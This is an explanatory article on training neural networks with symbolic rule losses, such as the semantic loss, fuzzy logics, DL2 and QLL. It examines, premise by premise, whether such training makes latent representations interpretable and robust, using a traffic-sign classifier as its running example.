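# Training neural networks with symbolic rules: do the representations become more interpretable and robust, and how can the claim be tested?

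## Neural networks, latent spaces and rules

Training with symbolic rules teaches a neural network from both labelled examples and logical statements that a person has written about the subject. For a network that recognises traffic signs, one such statement is that a stop sign is octagonal. Training adds a numerical penalty whenever the network's answers contradict the statement. Besides accuracy, people who build these systems often expect internal representations that a human can understand and a model that is harder to fool. *NeuroShield* (Shafiee Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) claims both for a traffic-sign classifier, and the system is simple enough to illustrate every part of the method.

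The method belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed the part of this field concerned with explanation and divided it into work that extracts symbolic knowledge from a network, work that injects knowledge into one, and hybrid architectures that contain both. A rule penalty is a form of injection that treats logic as a set of constraints on the network's answers. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) contrasts this approach with that of systems that treat logical sentences as rules or definitions.

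### From image to label

A neural network does arithmetic in a series of layers. The input to a sign classifier is a photograph, stored as a grid of numbers. The first layer multiplies and adds these numbers using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Layers near the end produce a much shorter list of numbers, called the photograph's representation (or embedding). In NeuroShield this list has 512 entries, computed by a modified ResNet-18, a standard image network. The 512 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the latent space. Photographs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together in this space.

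Small output modules, called heads, turn the point into predictions. One NeuroShield head classifies the sign as one of the 43 types in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of sign photographs. Other heads predict attributes such as shape and colour. All the heads take the same 512 numbers as input and output probabilities, such as 0.8 for "stop sign" and 0.4 for "octagonal".

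The shape head and the sign-type head run in parallel, so the network can name a sign without using its own answer about the shape. Other designs connect the two steps in series. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes predictors whose first part extracts properties from the input and whose second part infers the label from those properties. In such a design, a wrong answer about the shape can change the label.

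Training starts from random weights and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the network's answers are bad. It then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss (the gradient), makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. For this to work, the loss has to vary smoothly with the weights. A logical statement is either true or false, so researchers must translate it into a smooth quantity before using it in the loss.

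### Concepts and rules

A concept is a human-named property, such as "octagonal" or "red", that some part of the representation should encode. The designer chooses the name, but that part of the network may not encode the property. Labels for individual concepts are expensive to collect, and Marconato and colleagues note that most in-series systems are trained only on labels for the final answer. In their driving example, the rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and a unit named "red light" can respond to both without reducing the system's accuracy. Grounding is the match between what a unit responds to and what its name means.

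A rule is a logical statement about concepts and labels. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives "shark implies fish" and "shark implies not trout" as examples from image classification. "Stop sign implies octagonal" has the same form. It forbids one of the four possible combinations, a stop sign that is not octagonal. It allows an octagonal stop sign, an octagon that is some other sign, and a photograph that is neither a stop sign nor octagonal. A network that never predicted "stop sign" would therefore never break the rule.

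The direction of the implication also matters. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) uses stop-sign rules in both directions. "Not octagonal implies not stop sign" states a necessary condition and is logically equivalent to the rule above. "Red and octagonal implies stop sign" states a sufficient condition, and only this rule ever supports the answer "stop sign".

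### Adding the rule to the loss

Rule-based training minimises a sum:

**total loss = task loss + λ × rule loss**

The task loss measures how far the predicted sign type is from the correct label, as in ordinary training. The rule loss measures how badly the network's answers break the rule. The experimenter chooses the rule weight λ (lambda), which sets how much the rule loss counts relative to the task loss. This form is common, with small variations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, write the weight as w, while Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, add up one penalty per rule and multiply the total by λ. NeuroShield has two extra terms, each with its own weight. One ties the sign type to its attributes, and the other encourages the network to spread its confidence over signs that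 share the same attributes.

The weight λ controls how much the rule loss adds to the total loss. Suppose that for one photograph the task loss is 0.2 and the rule loss is 1.5. With λ = 0.1 the total is 0.35, and the two parts are of similar size. With λ = 2 the total is 3.2, nearly all of it from the rule. Training is ordinary when λ is zero. A very high λ risks producing a network that satisfies the rule but does the task poorly, for instance because it never labels anything a stop sign.

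The task loss needs the correct label for each photograph, but a rule loss can be computed without it, by comparing the network's answers with each other. If the sign-type head gives "stop sign" and the shape head gives "round", at least one of them must be wrong, though the penalty doesn't identify which.

### Where a rule can act

A rule can act on the final outputs, on a layer of named concepts, or on the geometry of the latent space.

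Rules on the final outputs relate labels that the network already produces, so they require no new parts. The simplest rule that Xu and colleagues studied requires exactly one class to be true for each image. Similarly, "shark implies fish" can be applied to a network that has an output for each. These rules can't include properties that the network doesn't output. For example, a plain sign classifier has no output for shape, so "stop sign implies octagonal" can't be applied to its outputs.

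To use that rule, the designer has to create units that stand for concepts, or find them. NeuroShield creates them as attribute heads. Giunchiglia and colleagues also describe work by Li and Srikumar, who attach rules to "named neurons", including some in the middle of a network. Dankworth and colleagues find concepts after training. They keep the network's weights fixed and fit a small linear classifier to one of its hidden layers, so that "octagonal" corresponds to one side of a flat boundary in that layer's space. They use these concepts to construct attacks on the rules, but their method also shows that a named concept need not be part of the original design.

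A rule on the geometry constrains where representations can lie. Kulmanov, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *EL Embeddings*, represent each class as a ball in a vector space and express "every C is a D" by placing the C ball inside the D ball. Apart from an adjustable margin, this holds when the distance between the centres plus C's radius is no more than D's radius. For traffic signs, the stop-sign ball would lie within the octagon ball. The balls in *EL Embeddings* represent entries in biological databases, not images, so an image classifier would also have to learn to place each photograph in the right balls. Huang and Raza (2026), in *Knowledge, Rules and Their Embeddings*, use a related idea. They define an energy that is low when the representation of a rule's condition fits that of its consequence, and train the network to lower the energy of valid pairs and raise that of corrupted ones.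 They contrast this with using rules "merely to regularize a final classifier".

Claims about interpretability are usually about the latent space, but many rule losses, including NeuroShield's, act further downstream and affect that space only indirectly. The gradient of the penalty passes back from the heads through the shared 512 numbers and into the layers that compute them. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues argue that this forces the network to organise its features around consistent attributes. But each attribute head also has two layers of its own, and training can lower the penalty by adjusting their weights while leaving the representation largely unchanged. An experimenter has to measure how much of the change occurs in the heads and how much in the representation.

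### Rules in training and rules at prediction

A rule loss is used only during training, and the finished network computes its answers like any other network. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that such methods cannot guarantee that the outputs obey the rules. Marconato and colleagues add that a network may break the rules on new inputs even if its penalty (in their case the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues) reached exactly zero in training.

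The alternative is to keep the rule in place when the model makes its predictions. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, tried both, using the same kind of logical formula either as a penalty or inside a final layer that enforces it. The layer assigns zero probability to every forbidden combination and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. Take the photograph from before, with 0.8 for "stop sign" and 0.4 for "octagonal", and treat the two answers as independent:

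| Combination | From the network alone | After the layer enforces the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign, octagonal | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Stop sign, not octagonal | 0.48 | 0 |
| Other sign, octagonal | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Other sign, not octagonal | 0.12 | 0.23 |

A network that used the rule only in training would output "stop sign, not octagonal" for this photograph, which breaks the rule. With the layer, the output is "stop sign, octagonal", which is consistent with the rule. But the layer doesn't change the underlying network's representation of the photograph, and that network still gives "octagonal" a probability of only 0.4.

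If a rule were wrong, such as "stop sign implies round", the layer would prevent the network from producing the correct answer, whereas the penalty would only push training toward wrong answers, and the labelled examples could still outweigh it.

This distinction determines what an experiment can show about representations. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) examined models with a symbolic layer under backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a small visual mark in the training data so that the trained model gives a wrong answer whenever the mark appears. The layer could block wrong answers that contradicted the rules but not those the rules allowed, and the neural part still learned to respond to the mark. Because the protection came from applying the logic at prediction time, this result is not evidence that a rule loss used only during training would protect a model.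 However, the layer also acts during training, and Marconato and colleagues report that a penalty and a probabilistic layer have the same effect on the underlying network if training reaches its optimum.

### Interpretable, robust, and compared with what

A representation is interpretable to the extent that a person can find the named concepts in it and trust that each one matches its name. A model is robust to the extent that it still gives the correct label when its input changes in ways that don't affect what that label should be.

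The definition of robustness covers quite different situations. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues test robustness to tiny changes that an attacker computes, which alter each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Oneto and colleagues use the word to mean tolerance of conditions that differ from those in the training data, and of errors in the training labels. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another, so a claim of robustness needs to specify which kind of change it covers.

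Measurements of interpretability or robustness mean little without a comparison. An ablation tests one component of a system by retraining the system without it and checking what gets worse. A confounder is any other difference between the compared systems that could explain the result. For example, a sign classifier with rules usually has extra heads and a table listing the shape and colour of every sign, both of which the plain classifier lacks. If the classifier with rules does better, the cause may be the rules, the extra information or the extra weights.

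Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, adding a loss term for the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy was 98.4%, against 78.5% for a network trained on the labelled images alone. When they replaced the rule loss with an entropy penalty, an older technique that rewards confident answers, accuracy was 96.3%, so around nine tenths of the apparent gain from the rule was available without it.

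## Turning a rule into a training loss

The smoothly varying number that replaces a rule's "true" or "false" can come from degrees of truth, probabilities or distances in a vector space. When the network breaks a rule, this choice determines which of its answers training changes and by how much.

If the network gives a photograph a value of 0.9 for "stop sign" (A) and 0.6 for "octagonal" (B), it is more confident in A than in B, which conflicts with the rule "A implies B". Training can reduce the conflict by raising B, lowering A, or both.

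### Fuzzy logic

In fuzzy logic a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. "Not A" has the value 1 − A, but "and", "or" and "implies" each have several competing definitions. These agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and differ in between. Four common definitions of "A implies B" give the following values for the photograph:

- **Łukasiewicz:** 1 − A + B, capped at 1, which gives 0.7.
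- **Goguen:** B / A if A is larger than B, and otherwise 1, which gives 0.667.
- **Reichenbach:** 1 − A + A × B, which gives 0.64.
- **Gödel:** B if A is larger than B, and otherwise 1, which gives 0.6.

They also differ in when the rule holds. If both answers were 0.5, Reichenbach would give 0.75. The other three would give 1, which would leave nothing for training to correct.

Serafini and Garcez applied this idea to neural networks in 2016 with Logic Tensor Networks. Each predicate, such as "octagonal", is a network that takes an object's vector and returns a degree of truth. The program computes the truth of "stop sign implies octagonal" for each photograph in a batch, then combines the results into a single truth value for the rule across all of them. Training raises that value. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) places Logic Tensor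 Networks in a larger family of differentiable fuzzy logics and derives the slopes of the standard operators.

How the truth values for individual photographs are combined matters a lot. If the minimum is used, only the photograph that breaks the rule worst affects training, and it may be a genuine exception. The Łukasiewicz version has zero slope unless the average truth value is very close to 1. By van Krieken and colleagues' formula, the slope is non-zero for about one in 3.6 million sets of ten truth values drawn at random. Multiplying the truth values and taking the logarithm works much better, because the result is a sum to which every photograph contributes separately.

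Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 (2019) for deep learning and dropped the 0-to-1 scale. A DL2 penalty is zero when the constraint holds and can grow without limit when it doesn't. The penalty for "x is at most y" is x − y, or zero if that is negative. "And" adds penalties and "or" multiplies them. DL2 has no implication, but a user can write the rule as "A is at most B", which gives a penalty of 0.3 for the photograph. This penalty is one minus the Łukasiewicz truth value, so DL2 and Łukasiewicz logic can train a network with the same loss. DL2 also needs a workaround for negation. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), whose software implements DL2 alongside fuzzy logics, describes applying negation to the individual comparisons, so that "not (x is at most y)" becomes "x is greater than y".

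Both systems change the network itself. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) contrasts them with systems such as DeepProbLog, which pass the network's outputs to a symbolic reasoning engine as uncertain inputs.

### The semantic loss

Xu and colleagues started from probability instead. Imagine deciding each statement by tossing a biased coin, with the network's outputs as the biases. Some of the resulting combinations obey the rule and some don't. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of getting one that does:

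**semantic loss = −log Σ P(combination), summed over the combinations that obey the rule**

The probability of each combination is the product of p for each true statement and 1 − p for each false one. The rule "A implies B" forbids only "stop sign, not octagonal", which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, and the loss is −log 0.64 = 0.446 (natural log).

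The Reichenbach implication also gave 0.64, so for a single implication the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the Reichenbach value. The Łukasiewicz value of 0.7 is higher because it adds the probabilities of "not A" (0.1) and B (0.6), which counts their overlap of 0.06 twice.

The probabilistic and fuzzy calculations give different results when a statement appears more than once. Suppose a second rule is "stop sign implies red", and the network gives "red" 0.6 as well. The probability that both rules hold is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.424. Multiplying the two fuzzy values gives 0.41, because that calculation treats the two appearances of "stop sign" as unrelated. A fuzzy loss can therefore change when someone rewrites a rule in a logically equivalent form, while the semantic loss stays the same. Xu and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is the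 only one that satisfies a set of axioms they consider natural. They also tried two fuzzy encodings of "exactly one class is true". One always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave a useful training signal.

This precision can require a lot of computation. The number of combinations doubles with every statement, so 43 sign types alone allow about 8.8 trillion. Xu and colleagues avoid listing every combination by compiling the rule into a circuit of ANDs and ORs. The alternatives of each OR exclude one another and the parts of each AND share no variables, so the program can replace every AND with multiplication and every OR with addition. For example, "A implies B" becomes "not A, or else both A and B". If A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.6, the circuit computes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Evaluating the circuit and computing its gradients takes time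 proportional to its size.

Some rules have no small circuit. In 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues had to discard constraints whose circuits grew too large, even with current compilation tools. Circuit size is rarely a problem for a table of traffic-sign attributes, though. If every row specifies one sign type and all its attributes, only 43 combinations are valid.

For harder rules, the loss can make a large difference even when every training example has a label. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a 4-by-4 grid, with a rule that the selected edges must form a valid path between the two endpoints. Adding the rule loss raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70% and the share of entirely correct outputs from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 86% to 83%. About four in ten outputs were valid paths but the wrong ones, since the rule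 doesn't specify which valid path is shortest.

### Which answer changes

In the example, the semantic loss has these slopes:

- The slope on A is (1 − B) / 0.64 = 0.4 / 0.64 = **+0.625**. Raising A increases the loss, so training lowers A.
- The slope on B is −A / 0.64 = −0.9 / 0.64 = **−1.406**. Raising B reduces the loss, so training raises B.

Training does both, and pushes on B 2.25 times as hard as on A. This ratio is different for the other logics. The table below uses one minus the truth value as the loss for the fuzzy logics. The last column shows where the answers would end up if they could move freely in small steps and nothing else acted on them.

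| Loss | Truth of the rule | Slope on A | Slope on B | Final A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic loss | 0.64 | +0.625 | −1.406 | 0.81 and 1.00 |
| Reichenbach | 0.64 | +0.40 | −0.90 | 0.81 and 1.00 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Goguen | 0.667 | +0.74 | −1.11 | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Gödel | 0.60 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.90 and 0.90 |

So the same photograph and the same rule can, depending on the loss, make the network confident that it sees an octagon or leave it uncertain about both the stop sign and the octagon. The Gödel loss never lowers A, even when a stop sign is implausible.

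In a real network, the output function and the labels also affect the balance. The answers usually come from a sigmoid function, which maps a raw score to a value p between 0 and 1 and multiplies each slope by p × (1 − p). On the raw scores, the semantic loss has slopes of about +0.056 and −0.338, a ratio of six to one, because an answer already near 0 or 1 is hard to move. If the photograph has the label "stop sign", the cross-entropy task loss pulls A upwards with a slope of −1.11 on the answer itself, and the rule loss would need a weight λ above about 1.8 to reverse that. Without a label, nothing opposes the downward push on A.

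That push can dominate training, because most photographs don't show a stop sign. Suppose the network gives both "stop sign" and "octagonal" a value of 0.02 for a photograph of a speed limit sign. The rule is almost perfectly satisfied, yet the semantic loss has a slope of +1.0 on "stop sign" and only −0.02 on "octagonal". The sigmoid shrinks this gradient, but there are many such photographs. In the extreme, the network never predicts a stop sign.

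van Krieken and colleagues connect this imbalance to a classic puzzle about ravens. Most things that aren't black aren't ravens, so when a network reports a raven that isn't black, "raven" is usually the mistaken answer. Lowering A is therefore often correct. Their remedy is to bend the Reichenbach implication into an S-shape, which reduces the slopes where the network is already confident and consistent.

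### The independence assumption

The semantic loss calculates the probability of "stop sign, not octagonal" by multiplying the separate probabilities of "stop sign" and "not octagonal". This assumes that the two labels are independent for a given photograph, which is awkward when the rule links them.

A blurred photograph could equally well show a stop sign or a round no-entry sign. A sensible belief gives probability 0.5 to "stop sign and octagonal" and 0.5 to "neither", which never breaks the rule that stop signs are octagonal. But a network with separate outputs can only report 0.5 for each statement, and the loss then assigns probability 0.25 to the forbidden combination, "stop sign and not octagonal". The loss therefore penalises justified uncertainty. The penalty is 0.288, and the network can eliminate it only by setting the probability of "stop sign" to 0 or that of "octagonal" to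 1.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this happens generally. With independent outputs, the loss reaches its minimum only if some answers are exactly 0 or 1 and those answers alone guarantee the rule. They also showed that the minima can be disconnected. When a network learns to read two digits from their sum alone, each minimum is an isolated point in the space of probabilities. A network that has settled on the wrong pair of digits can't move gradually to the right pair without increasing its loss.

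Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the bias towards probabilities of 0 or 1 to how researchers apply the loss. They built traffic lights out of handwritten digits, with the rule that red and green can't both be on. When their training data included examples with both lights on, labelled as violations, they didn't see this bias. They also tried a network that gives a joint probability to each of the four combinations of lights, which avoids the independence assumption. On inputs that obeyed the rule, it gave most of the probability to the same combination whichever lights were on.

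Their result shows that negative examples help, but a rule such as "stop sign implies octagonal" has none, because no real photograph shows a stop sign of another shape. The original definition by Xu and colleagues also has no term for them. The objection by van Krieken and colleagues therefore still applies to background rules that are always true. It also affects interpretability, because a value of 0.99 for "octagonal" may reflect the penalty more than the evidence in the photograph.

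### How the logics compare in practice

In their 2020 experiments, van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. The rules linked the digits to a second, learned predicate for "these two images show the same digit". One rule was that if both images show a zero, they show the same digit. Without rules, accuracy was 95.2%. Varying only the implication gave these results:

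| Implication | Accuracy | Share of the push that went to B | Share of pushes on B that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 99% | 0% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% |

The two of the four logics that relied almost entirely on raising B made the network worse than having no rules. The difference between Reichenbach and Łukasiewicz is too small to mean much, given that the baseline alone varied by about 0.2 points.

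When all the operators came from a single logic, the product family did best, at 96.5%. However, that run used a rule weight of 10 while the others used 1, so the weight could explain part of its advantage. Among all the operator choices, the best result was 98.0%, from a mixture that no longer satisfies the usual laws of logic. A ladder network, a semi-supervised method that uses no rules, had already reached 98.9% with just 100 labels.

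The problem with weights is general. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, found that the weight on the rule loss was difficult to tune and very influential. Differences in results between logics can therefore easily come from how well the weights were chosen.

There is also a mathematical limit on how good any of these logics can be. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no definition of "and" on the real numbers can have all three of the following properties:

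- "A and A" has the same value as A.
- Grouping makes no difference, so "(A and B) and C" equals "A and (B and C)".
- Improving any one part always improves the whole, so every part receives a training signal.

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) give up the first property. In their logic, QLL, a value can be any real number, lower values are truer, and a rule holds when its value is zero or less. "And" is a smooth version of the maximum, and "A implies B" is the value of B minus the value of A. Because a satisfied rule can have a range of values below zero, the slope doesn't disappear once the network obeys the rule.

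They compared QLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics and a smooth version of Signal Temporal Logic (STL), running each with five seeds. Training looked for the worst violation of a rule within a small region around each image, then adjusted the network to reduce it. The researchers checked the finished networks in two ways. An attack used gradients to search for a violation near each test image, and a formal verifier tried to prove that none existed. These are some of their results for handwritten digits, where the rule was that the correct digit keeps the highest score when every pixel can change by up to 0.2:

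| Training | Accuracy | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved there was none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% |

The verifier found a real violation near more than 99% of the images it checked for the Gödel network, even though the network did very well against the attack. The attack probably missed these violations because it follows the slope of the rule loss, which is flat in fuzzy logics wherever the rule holds and so gives the search no direction. Anyone who measures rule satisfaction with the same loss that trained the network risks overestimating it in the same way.

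QLL's lead is large but varies across seeds, with a standard deviation of 23 points. It was much smaller on a dice task, where the rule was to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. The verifier confirmed the rule for 14.7% of images with QLL and 6.2% when training used no rule, while DL2 and the fuzzy logics all scored below 6%. In another test, the rule contained no "and" or "or", and QLL and STL tied at 93.4% against 24.2% for DL2. Their advantage there must come from the range of values and the slopes that remain in that range. Flinkow and colleagues say they can't yet separate this effect from the effect of the connectives, and they describe their experiments as demonstrations.

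It is still unclear which logic is best suited to training, according to *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026). The 2020 and 2026 comparisons measured accuracy, the correctness of updates and how well networks followed the rules, so they can't show which logic produces the most interpretable latent space.

### Geometry and energy

In the ball construction of Kulmanov and colleagues, the penalty (leaving out the margin) is the amount by which the stop-sign ball sticks out of the octagon ball:

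**penalty = max(0, distance between centres + radius of A − radius of B)**

Suppose the centres are 1.5 apart, the stop-sign ball has radius 1 and the octagon ball has radius 2. The penalty is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5. Training can reduce it by moving the centres closer, shrinking the stop-sign ball or enlarging the octagon ball. The last two correspond to lowering A and raising B, so this loss has a similar ambiguity to the logical losses. Even shrinking the stop-sign ball to a point, or expanding the octagon ball to cover everything, would help satisfy the rule.

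Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, brought this construction into the analysis of a neural network. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The model was a protein language model, which processes protein sequences much as other language models process text. They reserved some of the entries for named biological concepts and minimised three terms together:

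**total loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ × annotation loss + λ₂ × rule loss**

The annotation loss uses labelled proteins to train each reserved entry to represent its concept. The rule loss covers four kinds of statement, including "every C is a D" and "anything that is both C and D is an E". The weights that detect a concept are also that concept's position in the geometry, so the rules act directly on directions in the autoencoder's latent space. The protein model's vectors are only an input, so the rules change how the autoencoder decomposes the model's representation but not the representation itself.

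Energy-based losses, such as Huang and Raza's, score pairs. A network might predict the representation of "octagonal" from that of "stop sign", with the energy defined as the squared distance between the prediction and the actual representation. Lowering the energy of valid pairs isn't enough, because a network could map every input to the same point and reach zero energy for all of them. Training therefore also needs corrupted pairs, such as "stop sign" with "triangular", and a common loss requires their energy to exceed that of valid pairs by some margin m:

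**loss = max(0, m + energy of valid pair − energy of corrupted pair)**

If the valid pair has energy 0.5, the corrupted pair has energy 1.0, and the margin m is 1, the loss is 0.5. If the energy is plain distance, it is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish "stop sign implies octagonal" from "octagonal implies stop sign". An energy based on a predictor that runs from the condition to the consequence can distinguish the two rules.

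### What reaches the latent space

Changing only the heads can almost completely satisfy a loss on the outputs. Suppose each head is a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid, and we freeze the 512 numbers that the heads receive. If we then copy the stop-sign head's weights into the octagon head and add 5 to the octagon head's raw score, "octagonal" always scores higher than "stop sign", and the semantic loss stays below 0.006 for every possible photograph. The latent space hasn't changed, and the octagon output is now a second stop-sign detector with a lower threshold.

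The rule alone would not rule out this solution, but labels for shape would, because a network like that would get the shape of many other signs wrong. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows more generally that a system can satisfy every constraint while its concepts differ from the intended ones.

In ordinary training the representation isn't frozen, and some of the gradient does reach it. With two linear heads, though, the gradient of the rule loss for one photograph is always a combination of the two heads' weight vectors, so at any given step it can directly change the representation along at most two of its 512 dimensions. More rules and deeper heads let the gradient act on more dimensions, but they also give training more ways to satisfy the rules without reorganising the representation. A simple check is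 to freeze the representation and train only the heads with the same rule loss. If the loss falls just as far, satisfying the rules didn't require a better representation.

Representing concepts as balls constrains the space more directly. If the stop-sign ball lies inside the octagon ball, any photograph placed in the first is also in the second. But the containment penalty moves only the balls. Another part of the loss, usually one that depends on labels, positions the photographs. An energy loss can move the representations if its gradient passes through the encoder that produces them. Even then, it controls only how well the pairs fit, and a flexible predictor, rather than the representations, can produce much of that fit.

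Finding rule-like geometry in a trained network is also weak evidence that a rule loss put it there. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) treats each attribute as one side of a flat boundary in the embedding space and each concept as the region where all its attributes hold. Adding attributes shrinks the region, so a more specific concept lies inside a more general one. Xiong reports this nesting in the embeddings of language models trained without a rule loss. If ordinary training can produce this structure, crediting the rule loss requires showing that a network trained with it has more of the structure than an otherwise identical network trained without it.

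## The argument for rules, premise by premise

Advocates of training with rules say that it changes the network's internal representation as well as its answers. Huang and Raza write that rule supervision "explicitly organizes the internal latent space". In their plots of heart patients, a model trained with rules places high-risk and low-risk patients in separate clusters, while a model trained without rules spreads them along a gradient. But a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly in both models, so the representation learned without rules also contained the diagnosis.

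Critics reply that a network trained with a rule loss is still opaque. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) contrast a rule loss with an explicit reasoning step in the model, which a person can inspect to see how the predicted concepts led to the answer. If the rules appear only in the training loss, the model has no such step at prediction time.

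In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie make a related criticism of Logic Tensor Networks, calling their representations "highly entangled" and saying that readable rules are hard to extract from them. They don't measure the entanglement, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. Their own method approximates an ordinary network with a decision tree and keeps the most useful rules. On a breast cancer dataset, four rules reached 92% accuracy, against 94% for the network. So readable rules don't require a rule loss, although the rules extracted this way describe the network's behaviour and not its latent space.

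The disagreement is easier to test after splitting the argument for rule losses into four premises:

1. Training makes the rules hold, on new inputs too.
2. Few representations both solve the task and obey the rules, and in those the concepts mean what their names say.
3. Such concepts help a person to predict or correct the model.
4. Features tied to rules stay stable when irrelevant features change.

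The case for interpretability needs premises 1, 2 and 3, and the case for robustness needs premises 1, 2 and 4.

### Premise 1: the rules hold on new inputs

A rule applies to every photograph, so it is reasonable to hope that a network trained to obey it will also obey it on photographs it has never seen. Flinkow and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They trained networks on pictures of clothes and shoes with the rule that the correct class of a garment must score higher than every type of footwear, and the correct class of a shoe higher than every type of garment. The rule had to hold even if every pixel changed by up to 0.1. A formal verifier proved this for 19.0% of the test images it checked when training used no rule, 31.0% with the DL2 loss and 87.2% with QLL. The DL2 figure varied by 19 points between seeds, so only the QLL improvement is clear.

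The main objection, which Marra and colleagues raise, is that a penalty lets training accept violations of the rule in exchange for accuracy. Attacks also overstated compliance for the DL2 networks, as they did for the handwritten digits. An attack found no violation near 99.8% of the images, but the verifier found a real violation near about 32% of the images it checked and ran out of time on another 36.6%.

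*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) instead enforces the rules with a final layer. On a task of finding paths through a 30-by-30 grid, its outputs were always valid paths, while competing methods that approximate the logic produced valid paths less than 7% of the time. But valid outputs are little evidence about the representation, because the layer corrects answers that the network underneath may still get wrong.

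Premise 1 can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the shape head correctly classifies a no-entry sign as round, but the sign-type head classifies it as a stop sign. These answers break the rule that stop signs are octagonal. The shape concept can still be accurate and stable, and it is useful because a person can see from the contradiction that something is wrong.

The premise is false for a particular system if the network breaks the rules on new inputs as often as an identical network trained with λ = 0. This comparison matters because ordinary training is often enough to make a network follow the rules. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reports that a model with no built-in constraints had a violation rate of 0.1% or less on seven of 11 datasets and between 10% and 20% on the other four. On those seven, a rule loss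 would have had almost nothing to correct.

An experimenter should also count how many real stop signs the network labels as both "stop sign" and "octagonal", because a network can satisfy the rule simply by never predicting "stop sign".

### Premise 2: the concepts get the right meaning

Every rule excludes some of the solutions a network could otherwise learn. Enough interlocking rules may exclude all but the intended meanings. This happens for some sets of rules, and Takemura and colleagues provide an algorithm that checks for it. In one of their examples, though, the rules leave eight ways to match four outputs to four digits, and two remain even after the meaning of one output is fixed.

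A network can satisfy the rules through a reasoning shortcut, in which its concepts have the wrong meaning. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, argue against what they describe as a loose consensus that background knowledge ensures good concepts. In an extreme case from Marra and colleagues, a network receives three images of handwritten digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by answering "zero" for every image, because 0 + 0 = 0.

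This network obeys the rule on every possible input, and no irrelevant change to an image affects its answers. Premises 1 and 4 therefore hold, even though the concepts are useless. The example does not affect premise 3, which only concerns concepts that match their names.

Even if the "octagonal" output is always correct, many different arrangements of the 512 numbers in the representation could produce it. The information might lie along one direction that a person can find easily, or a deep head might have to combine hundreds of numbers to recover it. Rules on the outputs don't favour the simpler arrangement, so the criticism about entanglement could be right even for a network with perfect concept outputs.

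Premise 2 is false if training can produce a network that solves the task and obeys the rules while its "octagonal" unit responds to something else. One successful run can't establish the premise, because the premise covers all the solutions that training might find. A better test is to train several networks with different seeds and compare their concepts with labels not used in training.

### Premise 3: people can use the concepts

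A person who sees "stop sign" next to "not octagonal" has a reason to doubt the answer, which the label alone wouldn't provide. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of information helps. They used concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then compute the label from them. In one study, 104 people played Blackjack while a model suggested moves. Some players also saw the concepts behind each suggestion, such as the total value of their cards.

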